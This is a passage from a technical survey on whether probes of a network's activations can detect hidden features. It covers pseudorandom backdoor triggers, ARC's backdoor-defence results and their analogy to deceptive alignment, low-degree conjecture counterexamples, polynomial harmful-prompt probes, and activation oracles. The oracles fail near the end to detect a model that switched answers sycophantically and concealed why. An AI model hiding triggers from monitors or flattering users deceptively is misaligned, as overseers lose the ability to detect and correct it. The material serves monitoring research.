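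Once the network has computed the trigger bit, the argument fails at every layer where the bit is still readable. A linear probe may be enough to read it there, as in the counterexample.

The layers in between contain partial results of the computation, and neither the theorem nor the counterexample settles what a probe can read from them. The definition of a pseudorandom function requires its outputs to look random to someone without the key. It doesn't cover intermediate values, and Bogdanov and Rosen stress that it makes no sense once the distinguisher has the function's full description. For instance, if the last step computes the trigger as the exclusive or of two stored bits, reading the trigger perfectly from those bits takes a quadratic probe. Reading it from an earlier step might take a much more complex probe.

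Other cryptographic results about safety testing explicitly assume restricted access to the model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that an efficient evaluator cannot detect certain hidden triggers when it sees only inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) has a similar restriction for filters separate from the model.

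Srivastava assumes, but does not prove, that evaluators who can inspect activations have a probe that is better than chance. Even a weak probe is useful for estimating how often a trigger occurs if its error rates are known. Let γ be the fraction of triggers it catches minus the fraction of other inputs it wrongly flags. The number of texts needed grows as 1/γ², so a probe with γ = 0.1 may need about 100 times as many as a perfect one.

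It is also unclear how a pseudorandom trigger would get into a model. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes its triggers towards this level of complexity, but lists the complexity of such triggers as an open question. Haralambiev also points out that a neural network can represent a pseudorandom function but cannot learn one from polynomially many samples. This is meant as an argument against non-linear probes, but it applies equally to training the model itself. Gradient descent on examples of a chosen pseudorandom trigger would not teach the model to recognise new examples. It remains open whether training could produce some other rule that is just as hard to predict.

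### The remaining layers as a probe

The failure at late layers has a more general cause. Let h be the activations at some layer, and let R be the function the remaining layers compute, so the model's output is R(h). If a feature affects the output enough for a quick test T to detect it there, then T(R(h)) detects it from h just as accurately. This probe may be large, but it is efficient because running the remaining layers takes less time than running the whole network.

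At the final layer, this probe can be linear. If the feature decides which of two tokens gets the higher score, the difference between the two tokens' rows of the readout matrix Λ gives the weights of a linear probe for the feature. At earlier layers, the probe has to include more computation. If each remaining layer were a polynomial of degree 2, a probe two layers before the readout would have degree up to 4, and one ten layers before it would have degree up to 1,024. Actual transformer layers are not polynomials, but the number of remaining layers still limits how complex the simplest successful probe can be.

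A feature that affects the output therefore cannot be hidden, in the existence sense, from all probes as deep as the rest of the network. Three qualifications apply to language models:

- Attention in later layers uses activations from earlier tokens, so the probe may need the activations at every position.
- If the feature affects only the end of a long answer, the probe has to generate the answer up to that point, which means running the whole network on each new token.
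- If the feature changes the output only occasionally, the probe is correspondingly less accurate. For a feature present half the time, a total variation distance of 0.1 between the two output distributions limits any test of the output to 55% accuracy.

A feature that never affects the output is outside the argument altogether. The network could compute it and then ignore it.

This does not contradict Haralambiev's theorem about inputs. An accurate probe exists at the first layer because the layers after it contain the whole computation of F_k, with the key in their weights. But someone who has only labelled activations from the first layer cannot learn such a probe, because that would mean learning a pseudorandom function.

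The remaining layers produce the output, but someone still has to judge whether it is harmful. If the harm is obvious from the output, running those layers as a probe gives the researcher only the information they would get by waiting for the answer. If the harm is not obvious, T is unknown, and knowing R is not enough to find it. A useful monitor needs a probe that is simpler than the remaining layers or works earlier, and the argument does not guarantee that either exists.

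### When an efficient defender can detect a trigger

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has studied the case in which a model's output looks normal even though something is wrong. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can recognise a backdoor trigger when the model encounters it. Inspecting the model in advance may not be enough, because Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that for some networks, no test can reliably detect a planted backdoor, even if it has all the weights and unlimited time.

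Christiano and colleagues define a game on a class of yes-or-no functions. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class. The game then draws a trigger x* at random from the distribution, and the attacker chooses a second function f* from the class that differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives the full description of one function and a single input, and has to say whether they are f and a random input or f* and the trigger. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender could then only guess.

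Christiano and colleagues proved that, without limits on computing time, the defender can win with near certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender draws a sample of inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses them to predict the correct label for the given input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

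The VC dimension of linear threshold functions of 4,096 bits is 4,097. If ε is one in ten million, each sample of about two million inputs has at most a one-in-five chance of including a point where f and f* disagree. With enough repetitions, the proof's bound on the defender's error is about 0.6%.

The general method takes exponential time, but an efficient learning algorithm can replace its slow step. A class of functions is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from labelled examples. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs and, with high probability, reach any required accuracy (Servedio 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). Christiano and colleagues proved that every such class has an efficient defence when ε is small enough.

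The converse is false, at least when the functions can consult a shared random table. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is easy to defend but that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose.

Decision trees give a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 10^(−12). If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees disagree on at least 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs, so a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the depths must be 20 or more. A random input reaches that depth in f at most 0.1% of the time, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*. The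 defender only has to run the tree once and flag the input if it reaches depth 20 or more.

This defence uses the path through the tree, which corresponds to a network's activations, and an understanding of how the tree computes its answer. It needs no labelled triggers or learning. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and think finding more of them is a promising direction.

For general circuits of polynomial size, however, they proved that no efficient defence is possible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The defender has the whole circuit and can compute every intermediate value, so no efficient probe of those values can reliably flag the trigger either. Haralambiev's corollary would need this kind of result, although this one concerns a single random trigger instead of a rule that covers half of all inputs. The result is also consistent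 with the argument about remaining layers, because the defender already has the output but does not know what the original function would have returned.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the same impossibility holds for circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with input length. Haralambiev notes that a standard transformer, without written reasoning, is limited to constant-depth circuits. Such circuits can be rewritten with logarithmic depth, so the question is also open for a single pass through a transformer.

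ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies these results to models that behave well in training in order to act differently later. The analogy is weakest where the defence relies on random triggers, since such a model's own reasoning would determine when it defects. The replacement models trained for the vote could also have the same problem. But developers can observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. Even in the case that ARC proved impossible to defend, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger.

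## Problems that efficient algorithms solve where low-degree polynomials fail

Several predictions in the earlier sections, such as the roughly 12 million labelled activations for the band feature, assume that no efficient algorithm does better than low-degree polynomials. Hopkins's conjecture stated conditions under which this should hold. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers found problems that meet more and more of those conditions but can still be solved by faster algorithms. The algorithms in this section tolerate noise at a constant rate, unlike Gaussian elimination and LLL, which also beat low-degree polynomials but fail with a little noise.

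### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code is a set of strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in many places, so a decoder can recover a codeword after some of its symbols have changed. *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) uses these codes to build two counterexamples.

In one such problem, the planted data are a random codeword from a family of binary codes. In the shortest code, which has 2,688 bits, any 89 bits of a random codeword behave exactly like fair coin flips, so polynomials of degree up to 89 have no advantage. For longer codes, this degree is about a thirtieth of the length. But an efficient decoder for the 2,688-bit code can correct 44 wrong bits, and the test uses it to output "planted" if the data lie within 22 bits of a codeword. Resampling 1% of a codeword's bits changes only about 13 of them, while a string of coin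 flips falls within 22 bits of a codeword less than once in 100,000 draws. Noise and independent entries under Q are therefore not enough for the conjecture to hold, and it also needs some symmetry.

The other counterexample is symmetric, but its data are real numbers. It uses a Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a polynomial at n points of a finite field. Each real number encodes a random position in the codeword and the symbol at that position, so shuffling the numbers loses no information. About 37% of the positions occur exactly once, and the decoder treats the rest as missing. Hopkins's noise replaces some of the numbers but leaves the others exactly unchanged. Holmgren and Wein therefore proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to every number instead, which would destroy the digits that encode the positions and symbols.

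### A polynomial hidden in a graph

Neither counterexample affected the conjecture for graphs. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, by Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari, refutes the version that covers longer running times, using a graph problem that meets all of the conjecture's conditions. Their planted graph contains a block in its table of edges. Each column of the block stores, in binary, a point α and the value p(α) of a random polynomial p over a finite field with about n elements. The other entries are coin flips, and a random relabelling of the vertices conceals where the block is.

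If p has degree below m, any m − 1 entries of the table are independent coin flips. At noise rate ε, Buhai and colleagues could take m as large as n^(1−6ε), so polynomials of degree almost up to n have zero advantage. By the usual rule, any successful test should then take nearly exponential time.

The test takes time n^(O(log n)). It guesses which vertices form the rows of the block, reads the pairs (α, p(α)), and runs a list decoder, which finds every polynomial that agrees with enough of the pairs. Noise damages many columns, but enough survive for the decoder to work. For n = 4,096, the block has 24 rows, and there are about 5 × 10⁸⁶ ways to choose them in order, so the test is of no practical use.

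The same construction defeats the repair that Holmgren and Wein had proposed if each bit is replaced with a normal random number of the corresponding sign. The data under Q are then independent standard normals, and weak Gaussian noise changes few of the signs. Buhai and colleagues also described a three-way table with two very short sides, where trying every ordering of those sides takes only polynomial time. That version has a different symmetry from the one Hopkins required, so it did not refute the polynomial-time conjecture for graphs, which stood for another year.

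### A largest eigenvalue that polynomials miss

Buhai and colleagues built a second problem that involves no codes. Under Q, the data are a random symmetric matrix with no positive eigenvalue. Under P, one eigenvalue is slightly positive. The test computes the largest eigenvalue and checks its sign. This test still works when we mix the planted matrix with an independent matrix from Q, in any fixed proportion short of complete replacement. Yet the advantage of polynomials goes to zero for every degree up to about n^(1/3).

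This contradicts the common belief that polynomials of degree a little above log n can do whatever spectral methods can. In the earlier example with 4,096 rows, the trace of the 88th power was enough to reveal an eigenvalue of 1.1 when the others were at most 1. Revealing an eigenvalue of 1.001 would take a power above 8,300. In the construction by Buhai and colleagues, the gap shrinks as an inverse power of n, so the required degree grows as a power of n.

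Wein explains why narrow gaps do not usually cause problems. In the standard problem of detecting a hidden direction in a noisy matrix, the noise that Hopkins adds weakens a barely detectable signal, so the eigenvalue test fails too. In the counterexample, the entries under Q are dependent, although any two are almost uncorrelated. Many applications of low-degree theory also have dependent entries under Q.

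### Activations near a low-dimensional subspace

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies a problem whose data look much more like a collection of activations. The data are N independent vectors of width d. Under P, a small fraction α of them lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, while the rest spread through the whole space. Under Q, each vector is λg, where g has d independent standard normal coordinates and λ is another standard normal number, so all directions are equally likely but the lengths vary widely.

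Jia and Vijayaraghavan's strongest lower bound concerns the simplest possible subspace, the single point zero. Suppose there are 10,000 activations and α is 0.001, so about ten are zero. These can be found by computing the length of each activation. But by their formula, polynomials of degree up to 100 in the whole dataset have an advantage of at most 0.27. At degree 15,000, the bound is still below 1.3. These bounds do not depend on the width d.

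Low-degree polynomials fail here because they cannot pick out a single point. A polynomial that is large at zero and small elsewhere must have a bump around zero, which narrows only slowly as the degree rises. At degree 100, the best bump covers the equivalent of about an eighth of the activations drawn from Q, or 1,250 of the 10,000. That number varies by about 33 from one sample to the next, so ten extra zeros are too few to detect.

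The result depends on how we measure degree. Hopkins's measure limits only the number of distinct entries in each term. The problem is easy by that measure, because one can count the activations whose first coordinate is zero, and each term of that count involves one entry. Ordinary degree and Hopkins's measure seem to behave roughly the same in the natural problems that Wein knows of, but they differ here.

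In a second version, the special activations lie on a line through zero in an unknown direction. Jia and Vijayaraghavan proved that P can then match Q exactly in its first k moments, for k of order √(log d/log log d), so polynomials of degree up to k have no advantage, however many activations one collects. But k is well below log d, so by the usual standard this would not count as evidence of hardness. The theorem for higher degrees covers only the version with zeros.

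The algorithm for the line rescales every activation to length 1 and compares all pairs. It outputs "planted" if two activations are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, which in effect means that their cosine is above 0.75 in absolute value. For d = 4,096, the cosine between two unrelated activations has a standard deviation of 1/64, so a false alarm is practically impossible. If ten of 10,000 activations lie on the line, 45 of the 50 million pairs exceed the threshold. A computer can check all 50 million in seconds.

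This test still works if an adversary moves every activation by up to a sixteenth of its length. It also works if fresh draws from Q replace any fixed fraction of the activations, though it then needs proportionally more of them. Larger subspaces take more computation, because the algorithm has to examine every group of activations whose size is one more than the subspace's dimension. For a ten-dimensional subspace and 10,000 activations, there are more than 10³⁶ such groups. Jia and Vijayaraghavan point to an earlier algorithm by Hardt and Moitra that works when the fraction of activations in the subspace is at least the subspace's dimension divided by d. For ten dimensions out of 4,096, that is about 0.24%.

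Rescaling also lets low-degree polynomials detect the line. Once every activation has length 1, the sum of the squared cosines of all pairs is a polynomial of degree 4 in the rescaled data. With ten activations on the line, this sum is about 18 standard deviations above its average under Q. The lower bound for zeros also depends on the varying lengths. Jia and Vijayaraghavan note that their key inequality fails for ordinary Gaussian vectors, whose lengths are nearly all the same, so a quadratic polynomial would detect the zeros. A researcher who normalises activations before analysing them would avoid much of the difficulty.

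In this problem, a few activations are very unusual and the rest are ordinary, so comparing small groups of activations finds the unusual ones. The same method does not help find the band feature from the earlier sections, because there every activation is random in all directions but one and no small group is unusual. The prediction of about d² activations for that feature therefore still holds. A low-degree bound is much weaker evidence when the feature is rare and the few activations that have it nearly line up.

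Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that statistical query algorithms also fail on the version with a line, because they have access only to averages over the whole population. If so, agreement between low-degree and statistical query bounds would not independently confirm that problems of this kind are hard.

### Easy systems of noisy equations

The k-XOR problem generalises 3-XOR-SAT to equations with k unknowns each. Low-degree polynomials fail on it when every small group of equations involves many different unknowns, a property called expansion. Several researchers had conjectured that expansion makes the noisy version of the problem hard for all efficient algorithms.

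In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou, Rosen and Sudan refuted a strong form of this conjecture. They label each equation with a string of bits and each unknown with a set of strings defined by a few linear equations. An unknown appears in an equation if its set contains the equation's string. The right-hand sides of the equations then form a codeword of a Reed–Muller code. Each codeword of such a code lists the values of a low-degree polynomial, modulo 2, at every string of a given length. Decoders for these codes can correct many random errors.

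With n unknowns, polynomials of degree up to n^(1−a) fail on this construction, for any small constant a > 0. The decoder solves the problem even when a third of the right-hand sides are wrong. It runs in time polynomial in the number of equations, which is about 2^(log² n) and so grows faster than any fixed power of n. Błasiok and colleagues can reduce the number of equations to a power of n if they assume an unproved property of Reed–Muller codes, but the noise rate the method tolerates then shrinks as n grows.

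The pattern of equations is fixed and carefully designed, so the problem lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required. The parities of features in the earlier section have random coordinates, so they have no such pattern to decode.

### A refutation of the polynomial-time conjecture

Songtao Mao refuted the remaining version in 2026, with a graph problem that meets every condition and has a very fast test. The construction depends on a whole number r, which is at least 3:

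1. Give each vertex a hidden string whose length is proportional to log n.
2. From each string, compute a longer vector of about (log n)^r bits. Each bit of the vector is a fixed polynomial of degree at most r, modulo 2, in the bits of the string.
3. Choose the strings so that no small group of vectors adds up to zero modulo 2.
4. Draw a random symmetric table of bits, with zeros on its diagonal and one row and one column for each position in the vectors. For each pair of vertices, take the rows where the first vector has a 1 and the columns where the second has a 1, and add up the table entries where they cross. Join the two vertices if the sum is odd.
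5. Shuffle the names of the vertices.

Any t edges touch at most 2t vertices. If t is at most a small constant times (log n)^(r−1), the vectors of those vertices are linearly independent, so the random table makes the t edges independent coin flips. Polynomials up to that degree therefore have exactly zero advantage. With r = 3 the degree is of order (log n)², more than the conjecture requires, and a larger r gives any fixed power of log n.

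The test looks for a pattern in how vertices connect to a small reference group:

1. Pick a group of anchor vertices, whose number is proportional to log n, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, write down a column of bits that records which anchors it is joined to.
3. Lengthen each column by adding products of its bits, up to a set number of bits at a time.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the lengthened columns add up to zero modulo 2. If they do, output "planted".

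The products are needed because elimination finds only linear relations. Suppose the third bit of every column is the product of the first two. The three bits may satisfy no linear equation, but if we add the product of the first two as a fourth bit, the third and fourth bits are always equal, which is a linear relation.

In the planted graph, each bit of a column is a low-degree polynomial in the vertex's hidden string, and so is each product of bits. Because the hidden strings are short, fewer than n^(1/4) of these polynomials can be linearly independent, so the √n columns must be dependent. In a random graph, the lengthened columns have more than √n bits and are almost certainly independent.

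This difference survives noise because there are so few anchors. A column stays intact if none of its edges to the anchors changes. With 60 anchors and 1% of edges resampled, about 55% of the columns stay intact. In general, if the noise rate is a small enough constant, more than n^(1/4) columns stay intact, and these are still dependent regardless of the others. The proof works only for noise rates below about 8%, and the limit may be much lower for a given r. This still refutes the conjecture, which predicted hardness at every constant noise rate.

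The test takes time proportional to n², the size of the graph. A variant reads only about n^(1/4)·log n edges. Mao also extended the example to Gaussian data using the same sign trick as Buhai and colleagues.

The example is highly artificial. The proof shows that suitable hidden strings exist, but nobody has an efficient way to find them. A program that generates the planted graphs therefore has to receive some information about the strings in advance, although the test doesn't need it.

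Mao's paper describes how AI models contributed. Mao first asked GPT 5.4 whether certain code-based constructions could be made symmetric while remaining easy to decode, and the model answered that the approach could not achieve both. Mao then drew on work by Jia and Vijayaraghavan and experimented with the eigenvalues and singular values of shuffled codewords. Mao reached the final construction and the rank test through several rounds of discussion with GPT 5.6. GPT 6 later helped reduce the running time from polynomial to linear in the size of the graph. Mao checked all the proofs.

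### The record of successful predictions

We currently have no stated set of general conditions that guarantees a bounded advantage implies hardness for graphs. Still, Wein's survey lists dozens of problems where low-degree predictions are consistent with the best known algorithms. Besides the planted clique and the other standard examples mentioned earlier, these include Gaussian mixtures, group testing, matching correlated networks, the single-index model and the search for a hidden non-Gaussian direction.

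This record consists of failures to find better algorithms, so it could change. For the planted clique, Wein reported in June 2025 that polynomial-time algorithms could find cliques of size ε√n for any constant ε > 0, and that decades of effort had produced nothing better. The planted clique does not strictly meet Hopkins's noise condition, because resampling a few edges breaks the clique. There is also less evidence about slower algorithms. Wein knew of no proof that polynomials of degree well above log n succeed where the best slower algorithms do.

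Researchers still use the method. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, acknowledges the 2025 counterexamples, calls the framework "a highly valuable tool" and derives new predictions about when estimating a signal is harder than detecting it. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (2026) cites Mao's refutation and adds further bounds. Buhai and colleagues are more cautious. They consider decades of failed attempts on the planted clique to be strong evidence in their own right that it is hard, but they advise against relying on a vanishing advantage for a new, little-studied problem, as cryptographers sometimes do. This advice applies to most questions about probes, which are also new and little studied.

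### Proposed repairs

The conjecture does hold under much stronger symmetry. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proves a version for lists of bits whose order does not matter, as did Hsieh and colleagues. A table of activations lacks this symmetry. The order of the activations does not matter, but moving a number from one activation to another changes the data.

Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude low-dimensional algebraic structure that efficient algorithms can still detect after noise is added. This condition is hard to state without assuming what the conjecture is supposed to predict, which is that no efficient algorithm succeeds, and Mao leaves the problem open. Buhai and colleagues doubt that any single tractable criterion can capture all efficient algorithms, and would rather establish exactly which algorithms a vanishing advantage rules out.

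Changing the measure of degree might help in some cases. Wein mentions a problem about splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums, where ordinary degree gives the wrong prediction and Hopkins's measure may give the right one. Hopkins's measure would also remove the example with activations at zero, but not Mao's example, because the two measures are the same for bits.

### Which counterexamples resemble activations

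The low-degree conjecture never strictly applied to a table of activations, even before the refutations. The table's entries are real numbers instead of bits, its rows and columns play different roles, and the coordinates of an activation are generally dependent. Predictions about probes have therefore always relied on the low-degree method's record on similar problems.

The counterexamples based on codes need exact algebraic relations among thousands of entries. Activations are unlikely to satisfy such relations by chance, though someone could design a network to produce them. The eigenvalue and subspace examples are more relevant because they need only dependent entries, a narrow gap between eigenvalues, or activations of very different lengths. Wein adds the example of heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are common. In the worst case, the moments are infinite, so polynomials of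 the data have no average, but a test that first transforms the data can still work.

Researchers can check for most of these problems with little compute before treating a low-degree bound as evidence that a feature is hidden. They can look at the distribution of activation lengths, normalise the activations and search for nearly parallel pairs. Comparing every pair among 100,000 activations of width 4,096 takes about 2 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a single graphics processor can do in minutes.

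## Polynomial probes tested on language models

Researchers can estimate the probe degree a feature needs by training probes of increasing degree on the same activations and comparing them on new texts. So far, raising the degree has helped a great deal with features that researchers designed to need it, but much less with features that developers want to monitor.

### Harmful prompts

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained polynomial probes to flag harmful prompts. Their score for an activation z is

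w₀ + w·z + Σ λ_{k,r}·(u_{k,r}·z)^k,

where the sum runs over degrees k from 2 to 5 and over r from 1 to 64. The part of degree k is therefore a weighted sum of 64 linear scores, each raised to the k-th power. For Gemma-3-27B, which has width 5,376, this probe has 1.4 million parameters. An unrestricted polynomial of degree 5 would have about 4 × 10¹⁶.

They trained the probe one degree at a time. They first fitted an ordinary linear probe, froze its weights, fitted the quadratic part to improve on it, and continued in the same way for higher degrees. A monitor can then stop at any degree, or compute the higher terms only for prompts on which the lower terms give an uncertain result. In their tests, this second option often matched the full polynomial while using little more computation on average than a linear probe.

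The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get around safeguards. Oldfield and colleagues averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens. They compared the polynomial with a linear probe, a separately trained quadratic probe and a neural network with about as many parameters as the polynomial. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, averaged over five training runs. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags).

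| Model | Linear | Degree 2 | Degree 5 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 85.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Average | 85.9 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.4 |

The average gain over a linear probe is 0.5 points at degree 2 and 0.9 points at degree 5. The degree-5 probe beat the neural network on all four models, but only by 0.3 points on average. These differences are hard to measure with 1,700 prompts, since an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. (Comparing two probes on the same prompts reduces this noise somewhat.)

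Gains were much larger for some kinds of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, the degree-5 probe was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear one on requests for private information about individuals and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. It beat a neural network by up to 6 points in some categories. These are the best results among many categories, each with only a fraction of the test prompts, so they probably overstate the gains a developer should expect.

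When Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on Gemma up to degree 10, the scores levelled off, so they used degree 5 elsewhere. Even at lower degrees, an extra term did not always help. The layer mattered about as much as the degree. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, degree 5 gained 1.3 points over a linear probe, but at layer 12, where both probes had their best validation scores, it gained only 0.2. A developer could have had most of the benefit of degree 5 by moving the linear probe to layer 12.

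The quadratic terms also don't reveal a simple rule. For a question about how to make a nuclear bomb, the Gemma probe's score up to degree 2 was 18.11, and the most influential pairs of neurons added only 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these interactions are spread over many neurons and hard for people to interpret.

### Features built to need degree 2 or 3

In the synthetic XOR and circular-parity tests described earlier, Lee and Kondor knew the required degree in advance. They then ran a similar test on two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. The models processed texts such as "A is true. B is false. C is true.", and linear probes recovered all three truth values perfectly. Lee and Kondor trained polynomials on the three probe scores to predict combinations of the truth values, and recorded the lowest degree that reached an AUROC of at least 0.99.

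AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. The curve plots the share of yes examples that a probe flags against the share of no examples it flags, at every possible threshold, so the area doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

At all six layers tested in each model, "A and B", "A and B and C" and "most of A, B and C" needed degree 1, the XOR of A and B needed degree 2, and the parity of all three needed degree 3. For the parity, linear polynomials had an AUROC of 0.42 to 0.48, quadratic ones reached at most 0.68, and cubic ones reached at least 0.999. Given perfect scores for A, B and C, these results mostly confirm the algebra of parities. The polynomials had only those three scores as input, so the test cannot show whether the full activation also has a separate direction for the XOR.

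Lee and Kondor used real English text for a harder task, determining whether a subject and verb agree in number. Agreement depends on the product of two features (singular or plural) at two tokens. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied them to both words, and trained further probes on the resulting 60 scores. They also trained probes directly on the two words' activations.

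| Input and probe | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 scores, linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| 60 scores, all quadratic terms | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| 60 scores, one product of two linear scores | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Both activations, linear | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Both activations, bilinear | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

The probe with a single product scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than the linear probe on the same scores. But each pair combined a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, so the model had never processed the two words together and could not have computed whether they agreed. Lee and Kondor paired the words this way so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the sentence. This design also made the task require degree 2. The result shows how to combine two activations well, but it does not show that language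 models represent agreement within a sentence in a form that linear probes cannot read.

The table also shows that a probe may fail to learn a function well even when its degree is high enough to express it. The probe with all quadratic terms can express everything that the single-product probe can, yet it scored 7 to 8 points lower. It had about 1,800 quadratic terms but only 4,000 training pairs, and it overfitted, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 on those pairs but 0.82 to 0.87 on new ones.

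Lee and Kondor tested probes for policy mismatch (answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one) on 2,000 responses they generated with Qwen-2.5-7B, half of them to harmful prompts. The probes took one score for risk and one for refusal as input. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.906 and the single-product probe reached 0.976. The linear probe would have scored 0.5 on a balanced XOR, and it probably did better here because one kind of mismatch was much more common than the other.

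Probes for ordinary grammatical features gained little or nothing from degrees above 1. On Pythia-70m, a linear probe for whether a word is singular or plural reached 91.9% balanced accuracy after 38 seconds of training, while a full quadratic probe reached 91.7% after 44 minutes. For conjunctions such as "a singular noun used as a subject", degree 2 added 0.2 to 2.0 points of AUROC over degree 1, and degree 3 added at most 0.1 more. In these experiments, only the three-way parity that the researchers had constructed clearly needed degree 3.

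### XORs that linear probes can read

A feature defined as an XOR needs a quadratic probe only if the network has not already computed it. Marks (2024) reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that linear probes can often read such XORs from a language model's activations, even when the two features are unrelated. The experiments used LLaMA-2-13B, with features such as whether a statement about a city is true.

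These XORs may be by-products of other computations. Let a and b be two features coded as 1 or −1, and suppose that a neuron outputs a + b when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is 2 when both features are present and 0 in the other three cases, which equals

½(1 + a + b + ab).

A linear probe can read a and b from other neurons and subtract them, leaving the product ab, which is the XOR up to a sign. Almost any neuron that responds to both features in a non-linear way contains some of this product. One commenter on Marks's post suggested that attention has the same effect, because heads that carry both features would contribute less to each one when both are present.

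Other commenters thought the XORs might be useful. Early layers can't adjust their output to what later layers will use, so a network might compute many combinations of features and use only a few. For example, an XOR with the presence of the word "not" could help a model track whether a negated statement is true. Marks found this hard to reconcile with XORs that seem useless for predicting text, unless the model has learned to compute XORs in general.

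Neither explanation implies that a model stores every XOR. With 50 features there are about 10¹⁵ possible XORs of two or more, far too many for each to have its own direction in a layer. One commenter therefore expected XORs of many features to be weakly represented or missing, and XORs of two to be less prominent than the features themselves.

Attempts to repeat the finding gave weaker results. One commenter, using product reviews and a different model, got above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. Another found XOR accuracy above 75% in Pythia-70m only at the last layer and at one point in training. An accuracy of 75% is ambiguous because small imbalances in the data can lead training to a linear rule that gets three of the XOR's four combinations right. AUROC is a better test because, with balanced features, a linear score built from the two features alone has an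 AUROC of 0.5. A reliably higher value means that the activation contains more than the two features.

Because the datasets were small, some of Marks's probes scored well below 50%, which should not happen with independent test examples. Marks trained on a random 80% of each of two sets of 1,500 statements, or 2,400 in total. If most of the training statements about India happened to be true, most of those left for testing were false, so a probe that had learned to associate India with truth did worse than guessing. Marks then ran a check with 10,000 texts. LLaMA-2-13B has a width of 5,120, so a probe trained on 2,400 statements could fit almost any labelling of them, and only its score on new statements is informative.

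If XORs are easy to read, probes might learn them by mistake. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect feature a, using only texts in which feature b is absent. In those texts, a and the XOR of a and b always have the same value, so both fit the training data equally well. A probe that learned the XOR would give the wrong answer whenever b was present. Yet probes often generalise better than we would expect from this argument.

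*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a reason why a probe would learn a single feature rather than an XOR, based on a toy network that computes "and" for many pairs of inputs. Linear readouts could recover both a single input and an XOR from the same neurons, but the XOR needed larger weights, with a sum of squares almost six times as large by the published formulas. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the single feature when both fit the data.

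### Language models that describe activations

A probe of degree 5 is still very simple compared with a language model. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned language models, which they called activation oracles, to answer questions in English about another model's activations. In 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples, the task was to identify words just before or after a given position.

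Because of that training, an oracle can often answer by reconstructing the nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where this does not help, and found them at or near chance on all three:

- In arithmetic, the oracle had to predict the number that the model was about to output. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, for every problem.
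- In a test for sycophancy, the model had switched its answer to match a user's preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle's AUROC for telling these responses from ordinary ones was about 0.55.
- In logic puzzles, the model sometimes lacked a key fact. The researchers gave the oracle identical words from complete and incomplete puzzles. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never named the missing fact.

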